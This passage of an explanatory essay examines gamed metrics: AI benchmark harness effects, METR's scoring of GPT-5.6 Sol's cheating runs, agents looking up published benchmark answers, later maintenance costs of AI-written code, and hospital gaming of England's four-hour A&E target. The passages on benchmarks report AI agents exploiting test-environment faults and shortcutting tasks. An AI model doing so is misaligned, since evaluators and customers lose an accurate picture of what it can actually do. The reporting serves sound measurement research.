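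| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent, $26,098 | 98.6 percent, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8 percent, $40,705 | 99.9 percent, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5 percent, $38,166 | 98.0 percent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 percent, $49,791 | 96.7 percent, $23,457 |

The best run with the Provider Adapter cost 28 percent less than the best run with the Standard harness, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort.

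OpenAI had suggested a reason for this kind of difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

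OpenAI changed both settings, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its own products do. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support OpenAI's view that the Standard harness lowered its models' scores.

ARC Prize considers both results useful. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games using that harness. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that results can come from either harness.

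According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general harness settings fair if any customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

The Decoder describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. People had built their own understanding of the first game into the harness, so the high score was weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

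The Provider Adapter doesn't have this problem, but comparing its results with those from the Standard harness can still be misleading. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

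The other 37 points came from the change of harness and, to a small extent, from choosing the best reasoning setting. Sol would probably have gained from the Provider Adapter too, as it did on the public games. Those games seem to be easier for Sol than the ones behind its 7.8 percent score, so we can't directly compare its 38.3 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent.

### Right answers by the wrong route

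An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues examined records of their runs and found eight cases on one benchmark where agents had looked up the published answers online. Other agents had guessed from common patterns instead of doing the required search. A shortcut can be legitimate if it also solves the user's problem, but a company with a new bug has no published answer for an agent to find.

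The researchers also found that, through human error, one harness contained examples from the benchmark, so its agents had seen some of the test material in advance. The researchers had already paid for the runs by then, and they removed the results from their analysis.

If many runs involve shortcuts, the rule for scoring them can affect the result more than anything else. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is based on how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run.

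In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
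|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A model tries ten tasks at each of three lengths, and the tester looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Ordinary failures | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate without cheating runs | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
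|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80 percent | 89 percent | 90 percent |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 percent | 71 percent | 80 percent |
| 32 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |

The time horizon is 8 hours if cheating counts as failure and 32 hours if the tester discards the cheating runs. If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate never drops to 50 percent on these tasks, so the tester has to guess how it would do on much longer ones. A small change in that guess can change the estimate by hundreds of hours.

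Discarding the cheating runs leaves only four runs at 32 hours. If one of them had turned out differently, the success rate there would be 75 or 25 percent instead of 50. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If a model tends to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve, discarding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes it look more capable.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer who wants finished work, since a program that only fools the scorer is useless to them. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success would give a misleading picture of how much useful work the model can do.

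METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours was far longer than it trusted its tests to measure. The 11.3-hour estimate had a narrower range, but any cheating run that METR missed would count as a success under all three rules. METR also thought the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often models cheated.

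METR therefore judged Sol's abilities from other evidence, including benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgement was only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied the benchmark results and had to approve METR's post. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

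### Successful tasks with human help

An agent usually works alone in a benchmark run, but at a company, people often step in to correct it. A report of successful tasks may not make these corrections obvious.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person about four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of those its agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

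This kind of help is a legitimate part of the system if customers will have someone to give it. It also fits OpenAI's description of an intern, since an intern has a supervisor. But successes achieved with it would be misleading as evidence that agents can do most of these tasks alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as closer to an extra layer of workers around human researchers than to a scientist pursuing its own ideas.

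We don't know how much help the agents needed. A person would need 600 hours to do 100 tasks that take six hours each. If agents completed all 100 with one intervention in 55 of them, people would spend about nine hours helping at ten minutes per intervention, or 110 hours at two hours per intervention. They would also have to check the results and deal with other tasks that failed. Some interventions may not be corrections, because a researcher might change their mind about what they want.

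The success rates are uncertain too. OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks where the outcome was unclear. If more of those tasks were failures than successes, the published rates are too high.

OpenAI also reported that its researchers were running more experiments than ever. The agents may be part of the reason, but the company said it also had much more computing power. More experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI warned that overall research progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as such figures.

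### Why not just test the best system?

People who use AI usually buy a product that includes a harness, tools and often retries, rather than a bare model, so it is reasonable to test the whole product. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) includes the prompt, tools and retry rules in the system under test, along with the model. On this view, removing a company's memory features to make a test fair leaves out part of the product that the test should measure.

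Kapoor and colleagues used leaderboard results to compare harnesses designed for particular kinds of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a programming benchmark. A customer who could use such a harness would therefore get better results than those from a test of the model in a basic setup.

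Using the same harness for every model isn't always neutral. On the website benchmark, Anthropic's models did better with one harness and OpenAI's did better with another, so using either harness for all the models would have favoured one of the companies.

For a buyer, the best configuration is often the right one to measure, as long as the buyer can get it at the reported cost. But TNW reports that after the Astra launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI didn't sell to customers.

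The argument is weaker when someone wants to know whether the models themselves are getting better. If a company changes the model and the harness together, customers may get a much better product, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. To find out, a tester has to run the new model with the old harness or the old model with the new one.

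## Costs that appear after acceptance: AI-written code

An agent can pass a coding test honestly, cheaply and on the first attempt, and still leave work for someone else. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong postage for parcels to Ireland, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent copies the whole postage calculation into a new function and changes one line. The postage is now right and the shop's tests pass. But when postage rates go up, someone will have to update both copies, and may not know there are two.

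A coding benchmark would count this as a success, because it usually checks only that the code passes a set of automated tests when it is submitted. The tests don't measure whether the next developer can read the code, whether it duplicates code elsewhere, or whether it makes the next change harder. They leave out both the technical debt created by the second copy of the calculation and the displaced cost of the time a colleague spends reviewing the code.

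### Would a maintainer accept it?

The maintainers of a software project decide which changes go into it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR counted a 68 percent approval rate as a score of 100 percent, so a model would score 50 percent if they approved 34 percent of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

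Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had missed faults already in the changes as well as costs that might come later.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thought better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. A maintainer who rejects untidy code is predicting that it will cause trouble, and may be wrong.

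### The same task from two starting points

To test such predictions, researchers have to see what happens when someone builds on the code. If an agent fails a later task, the cause may be the earlier code or the difficulty of the task itself.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by running each later task twice. The agent started once from code containing the developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. The task, agent and tests were the same, so apart from chance, any difference in success had to come from the code the agent inherited.

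Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The researchers checked that the developers' changes for each task passed the tests for that task and all earlier ones, excluding the few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test failed in the agent's version, the agent's code was responsible.

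The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks. The agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code (95 percent confidence interval, 4.1 to 7.2 points), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap averaged 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, when the agent had inherited two of its own changes.

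Both runs started from identical code, so any difference between them on the first task was due to chance. On that task, the agents did 1.8 points better in the run that later used their own changes, so chance doesn't explain why they did worse in that run afterwards.

The gap grew to 14.0 points when the researchers also required all the earlier tests to pass. Nearly all of it came from cases where the agent's earlier work was already failing some of those tests:

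| Agent's earlier code | Pairs of runs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from agent's code | Change in solving the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 percent | 1.9 percent | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 percent | 56.6 percent | −1.4 points |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 percent | 19.6 percent | −5.6 points |

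Part of the difference in the first row is automatic, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to repair it as well as do the new task. But the agents were also worse at the new task itself. In one project, an agent had to add a function that read its input from a piece of text. It split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and the tests failed. On the next task it copied the faulty method and failed again, though it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

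The agents never saw these tests, and the experiment kept their changes whether or not the changes passed. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent hadn't produced a valid change on the preceding task. A company that ran the tests before accepting each change would have caught many of the failures. The 5.6-point loss is therefore a better guide to what happens when agents work unsupervised than to the problems later caused by changes that have passed a proper check.

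The 647 pairs in which the earlier tests passed are more informative about accepted code. Pan and colleagues removed 28 because the agent's earlier changes had already solved the next task or because they couldn't check whether they had. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' when everything had to pass, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. The researchers concluded that such code is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

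That conclusion is a little too strong. If we count only whether the agent solved the new task, it did 1.1 points worse when it started from its own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a small disadvantage is still possible. The projects were also small, with a median of about 1,700 lines of code, so a clumsy change may have had less to interfere with.

A change can pass its tests and still cause failures later, as happened in one sequence of coding tasks. A developer had adapted a scheduling program to a newer version of Python with a single repair that covered a whole file. An agent given the same task repaired only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. On the third task, the agent that built on its own version failed 8 of 10 tests because newer code relied on the developer's file-wide repair.

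### Code that passes its tests and still gets in the way

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the contents of the functions involved, and asked an agent to write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and hadn't already solved the benchmark task. The agent then attempted that task twice, starting once from its own version of the functions and once from the human one.

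Starting from agent-written code lowered the success rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop across the four models, weighted by number of tasks, was about 5.5 points. GPT-5 showed no drop overall, while GLM 4.7 lost nearly 10 points. Some individual results depend on very few tasks, such as a 12.5-point drop for GPT-5 that amounts to two tasks out of 16.

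Differences in how the code handled bad input and errors were the clearest clue to the cause. For example, when a function looks up a customer's address and finds none, the human version might stop with an error while the agent's version returns a blank. Both pass the existing tests, but a later feature that relies on the error will print empty labels if it is built on the agent's version. Among tasks that the agent solved from only one of the two versions, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the versions differed in this way. These differences are far from a full explanation, however, because an AI judge linked the failing test to one of them in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

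Patel et al. and Pan et al. agree that common measures of code complexity do little to predict which agent-written changes will make the next task fail, but they disagree about whether code that passes its tests is otherwise harmless. The disagreement may come from differences in the software they studied. Patel et al. found their largest drop on a benchmark drawn from professional software, where tasks often involve several files. They also used older models, and rewriting a deleted function is a different task from adding a feature. Running SWE-Maintain's paired design on large commercial programs with current models would help settle the question.

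Later work on untidy code may also cost more, even when it succeeds. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues examined this using 465 agent-written changes from 246 projects. They scored the files in each change with CodeHealth, a measure of code quality from 1 to 10. Four AI agents reviewed each change, and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this process with three models.

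Agents reviewing code used 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens for each additional CodeHealth point, depending on the model. A typical change scored 2.8 in the unhealthy group and 9.7 in the healthy group. At those rates, the healthy change would take 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens to review. The size of the changes didn't explain the difference. Agents took more steps to review the unhealthy code but didn't make more comments.

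The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for file length. They think unhealthy files cost more because they are longer, so agents have to read more code. If so, splitting up a long file might save money, but tidying it without shortening it might not.

This study can't show that agents write worse code than people, because it had no human-written changes for comparison and the scores mostly reflected code that was in the files before the agent edited them. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the metric, but the team registered its hypothesis before it had complete results for any change, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

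Pan and colleagues compared tasks that an agent solved both from its own code and from a developer's. The agent used only about 3 percent more tokens when it started from its own code, and that difference could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because an agent's code can differ from a developer's without making the files much longer.

### Twice the changes and twice the reviewing

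In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of changes merged (added to the main version of the program) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

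By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Developers don't seem to have achieved this by splitting their work into smaller changes, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. They also worked only about one more day a month. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers' main estimate was that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

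The number of code changes at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages understate how much code is now added without human review. For every 100 changes that developers submitted before, 11 had no human review. They now submit 310, and about 99 have none, nine times as many as before.

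The share of remaining human reviews that included comments also fell. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, but the company's chosen metric would have been the same if nobody had read the code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8 percent said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers across 224 organisations that work on AI came to write fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no detectable AI involvement. AI authorship may therefore be only part of the reason for the decline, although some of those changes probably contained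 AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

Automated reviewers may not reduce maintainers' work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers of projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer went through about 14 percent more comments per change and 10 percent more changes. Contributors submitted more work after projects adopted the tool, especially in the first month. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

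### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. We might have expected it to rise if the company's reviewers had started letting bad code through. The share of submitted changes that the company merged fell gradually, but only from 91 to 85 percent.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because code that crashed a product as soon as it went live would probably have led to a larger share of changes being reverted. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of changes rose faster.

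When faults take months to appear, the revert rate can fall at first even as the share of faulty changes rises. Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month, and 5 percent of them contain a fault that forces a revert six months later. It has 5 reverts a month, or 5 percent of that month's changes. The company then doubles its output to 200 changes a month, and the share with faults also doubles, to 10 percent. For the next six months it still has only 5 reverts a month, all from old code, so its revert rate falls to 2.5 percent and quality appears to have improved. After that, it has 20 reverts a month, and the rate rises to 10 percent.

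The real company's records do not rule out something like this. The AI-written share of its changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and reached about 90 percent by the following April, when the data end. Much of the AI-written code was therefore less than six months old. The increase in output was also concentrated in newer parts of the software, which have had less time to cause problems.

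The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within 7 or 14 days, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the software. This check would catch only early faults. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without fault reports, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were using AI to clear faults that had annoyed customers for years or to repair new ones.

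Some problems would never lead to a revert. Nobody reverts a working postage calculation just because it duplicates an existing one. The next person to change the price spends an extra hour on it because of the duplicate, and the company would notice only if it recorded how long such changes take.

### More code than releases

Output can also look larger when we count an early step instead of the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by as much as 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases (versions packaged for people to use) rose by 30 percent.

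Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent is slightly unfair because the first figure includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood (2026) explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases did.

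Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, and Y is finished output, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of how poorly one replaces the other, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. But if people could also get through twice as much reviewing and release work, Y would reach about 2.27.

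If a company rewards developers for commits, the number of commits could rise a lot while what customers receive improves only a little. A gap between commits and releases doesn't show that the extra code is bad, because a single release can contain more features than before, and counting releases would miss that. Code written today may also ship months later, as Quartz (2026) points out, so part of the gap could close with time.

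Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. They found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even if no one downloads it.

### Will better agents repair it cheaply?

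There is a good argument for not worrying much about these costs. If agents keep getting better and cheaper, next year's agent may be able to clean up this year's code for very little, and a company that pays for the cleanup now would be overpaying.

Suppose a repair costs $100 today and the work it requires grows by 5 percent a month. After a year it would cost $180 at today's prices. If the price of an agent's work falls to a fifth of its current level over that year, roughly the slower end of recent price declines on benchmarks, the repair will cost only $36. The company should wait, provided the code does no damage in the meantime.

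The result changes if people have to check the repair. If half of the original $100 pays for a developer's time, and that time doesn't get cheaper, the repair will cost $90 for the developer and $18 for the agent. The total is $108, so waiting no longer saves money. The argument therefore depends on whether agents will need less supervision, as well as on their price.

In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated software teams of people and agents in 432 scenarios, including the buildup of technical debt and agents assigned to reduce it. Teams with capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but less capable agents gave no consistent advantage. An agent's ability mattered more than its price because better agents made fewer mistakes and needed less supervision.

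These results come from Herbold's simulation, and the argument depends partly on its assumption that refactoring agents, which reorganise code to reduce debt, work without human review. If people had to check the agents' work, repaying the debt would cost more. The largest cost in the simulation came from faults that reached customers, and repairing the code cheaply later would not compensate customers for money they had already lost.

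The experiments with real agents are also inconclusive. In SWE-Maintain, agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, but nobody had told them about those failures or asked them to look. In the study of automated review, the fixing agent left the median CodeHealth score unchanged, but its job was to respond to reviewers' comments, not to reorganise a file.

A company could test whether to postpone tidying AI-written code by taking a sample of changes it accepted in, say, 2025 and choosing at random which to tidy immediately and which to leave. Every six months it would give the current agents the same kinds of task on both sets of code and record the price of the agents, the hours people spent reviewing and correcting them, and any faults that reached customers. It would also ask agents to tidy some of the neglected code and record the cost. If the total for the neglected code,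 including the eventual repair, was lower than for the code tidied at once, waiting was the right decision. Two or three years of such records would be much more informative than a revert rate, particularly if they covered old and complicated programs as well as new ones.

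## When a gamed target still improves results: English emergency departments

In 2003, English hospitals hired agency staff and cancelled operations for the week when the government timed their emergency patients. The target has lasted more than twenty years, and hospitals have found other ways around it. Yet economists who linked millions of visits to death records found evidence that the target had saved lives as well as improving the figures.

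### The clock and the fines

The government announced the target in 2000. From December 2004, accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95 percent in November 2010.

For patients who walk in, the clock starts when they first speak to the receptionist. It runs for the whole visit, including examination and treatment, so a patient who sees a doctor after ten minutes can still exceed four hours while waiting for a blood test.

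Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. Hospitals that met it early, between March 2004 and March 2005, received extra money for investment. Fines came later. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that fell below 95 percent in any week of 2011–12 had to pay about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, compared with the roughly $140 it earned for treating an average patient.

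Under these fines, one more patient staying over four hours could cost a department thousands of dollars. A department that saw 1,000 patients in a week paid nothing if 50 of them stayed longer than that, but owed about $15,300 if 51 did. Departments installed software that tracked each patient's time and warned doctors as the limit approached, and most employed someone to monitor these times.

### How hospitals beat the clock

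Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of five responses that they considered gaming. The evidence was stronger for some than for others:

| Response | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Departures bunched at the four-hour limit | Recorded waiting times | The deadline changed when patients left, but not whether this harmed them |
| Extra staff in the measured period | Surveys of A&E doctors | Many departments did it, though those who replied may not be typical |
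| Cancelled operations in the measured period | Surveys of A&E doctors | Some hospitals did it, at the expense of surgical patients |
| Patients kept in ambulances outside | An inspectors' report | It happened, but not how often |
| Trolleys put in hallways and counted as beds | An inspectors' report | It happened, but not how often |

The hallway trolleys were a response to a related target, which required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients admitted as emergencies.

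Keeping patients in ambulances was probably the most dangerous response. Hospital staff waited to bring a patient in until they were confident of treating them within four hours, and meanwhile the ambulance couldn't answer another call. Bevan and Hood cite one fatal case. The King's Fund, a health research charity, described later media reports of the same practice, which were based on internal ambulance service documents.

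In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, or counted time before the hospital started timing their stay. But the survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which is hard to explain if hospitals had only adjusted their records.

Bevan and Hood said they didn't know how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Gruber and colleagues later checked for one kind of false reporting. If staff record times honestly, each last digit should appear about equally often. If they change 4:06 to 3:59, there will be too many nines. The researchers estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of records. This check couldn't detect time that patients spent in an ambulance before the clock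 started.

### A search for damage elsewhere

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for gaming and for "effort substitution", in which staff neglect work that the target doesn't measure. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) in England. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

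This makes widespread, severe damage less likely, particularly since the study covered every trust. But the study could only detect damage that appeared in the data, and an average across 155 trusts can hide serious problems at a few. Hospitals also changed their staffing and technology in the same period, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the target.

### What a spike at four hours can tell us

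The target applied to every public hospital in England at once, and no systematic records of A&E waits existed from before it, so Gruber and colleagues could not measure its effect by comparing places with and without it. They instead used the deadline itself, studying 24.7 million visits by 14.7 million patients to 184 major A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

The number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval after arrival rose and fell smoothly, except for a tall spike around four hours. There is no medical reason for so many patients to be ready to leave at that point, and data from a large American hospital had no such spike, so the four-hour deadline was the obvious explanation.

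They then set aside the part of the graph between 180 and 400 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and used it to fill the gap. The curve estimates how many patients would have left in each interval without the deadline. They chose 400 minutes because, with that cutoff, the extra departures before four hours equalled the missing ones afterwards, as they should if the deadline only made people leave earlier.

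They compared the curve with the actual departures and estimated that the deadline shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 percent. Patients who left within four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer saved an average of 59 minutes.

The effect on deaths is harder to measure because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without a deadline, 3,000 patients would leave between three and four hours after arrival, and 3 percent of them would die within 30 days. Another 1,000 would leave later, and 5 percent would die within 30 days. With the deadline, those 1,000 also leave before four hours.

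If leaving earlier did not affect anyone's health, we would expect 140 deaths among the 4,000 patients, 90 in the first group and 50 in the second. If only 120 die, the deadline has prevented 20 deaths, or about 14 percent. Yet the death rate among patients leaving between three and four hours would be 3 percent with or without the deadline, because the sicker patients added to that group would hide the benefit.

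The researchers couldn't observe what the two death rates would have been without a deadline, so they estimated both by fitting another smooth curve, this time to the death rate at each length of stay.

The method assumes that, among patients who would have stayed equally long, hospitals didn't choose healthier ones to hurry. If they did, fewer of the hurried patients would have died even without the deadline, and the estimate would overstate the deadline's benefit. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation with patients' ages in place of deaths. A deadline can't change anyone's age, so an apparent effect on age would mean that hospitals had selected whom to hurry. They found no such effect on age or on several other characteristics. Patients of the same age can still differ in ways the records don't capture.

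The method also assumes that the deadline doesn't affect patients who leave within three hours. That would be wrong if doctors neglected them to attend to people approaching the four-hour limit. When many patients were close to the limit, new patients likely to need more than three hours waited longer, but the researchers found no comparable delay for those likely to leave sooner. The results changed little when they started the gap at 160 or 200 minutes instead of 180.

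### Fewer deaths and more admissions

Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14 percent among affected patients. The estimated reduction in deaths within a year was 3 percent, partly because more patients had died of other causes or later in the same illness by then. The version of the study they published in 2023 also gives 14 percent for deaths within 30 days.

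The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts the one-year death rate at 8.7 percent with the target and 9 percent without it. Among roughly 5 million patients, that difference amounted to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost was between £20,000 and £30,000 per quality-adjusted year of life gained, about what the health service routinely pays for new treatments.

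Hospitals had also gamed the target, as critics suspected, by admitting more patients to wards as the limit approached. These extra patients received little treatment there, and the researchers concluded that many of the admissions were "just placeholders to meet the four-hour target". The extra admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Doctors also ordered more tests in A&E, which raised costs modestly.

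The extra admissions could have saved lives if patients were safer on a ward, so the researchers compared groups of patients. The reductions in waiting time and deaths both varied with how ill patients were. The increase in admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but the reduction in deaths didn't. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions didn't, although the researchers warn in their summary on VoxEU, a website for economic research, that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

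Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England that also linked long waits to deaths. It found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. Sicker patients may have waited longer, so delay may not explain all of those deaths. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the study to argue against a plan by NHS England, which runs the health service, to abolish the four-hour target.

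With 24.7 million visits, the method's assumptions are probably a bigger source of doubt about the 14 percent than chance. The estimate describes what would happen if the deadline disappeared but staffing and technology stayed the same, so it excludes any benefit from the extra staff and software that hospitals acquired because of the target. It also excludes harm to people who weren't in A&E, such as a surgical patient whose operation the hospital cancelled or someone at home waiting for an ambulance.

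### What a last-minute admission does

Imagine a woman with chest pain who has been in A&E for three hours and fifty minutes. Her blood test isn't back, so the doctor admits her to a ward. The result is normal, and she goes home the next morning without further treatment.

Her admission was a workaround, because it ended her recorded wait without speeding up the laboratory. It also took up a bed overnight at the government's expense. But she may have been better off than if she had spent another three hours in a crowded department. And if the approaching deadline led a doctor to examine her sooner, that earlier examination might have saved her life had the test found a heart attack.

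The spike in departures shows that hospitals were responding to the deadline, but not whether patients were healthier or sicker as a result. Answering that requires a separate measure of patient outcomes, such as deaths within 30 days.

Another hospital target had a much worse outcome. Bevan and Hood describe an eye department that met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. In the multitask model's terms, new and follow-up appointments competed for the same clinic hours, whereas getting emergency patients through A&E faster was often part of treating them well.

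### The target in 2026

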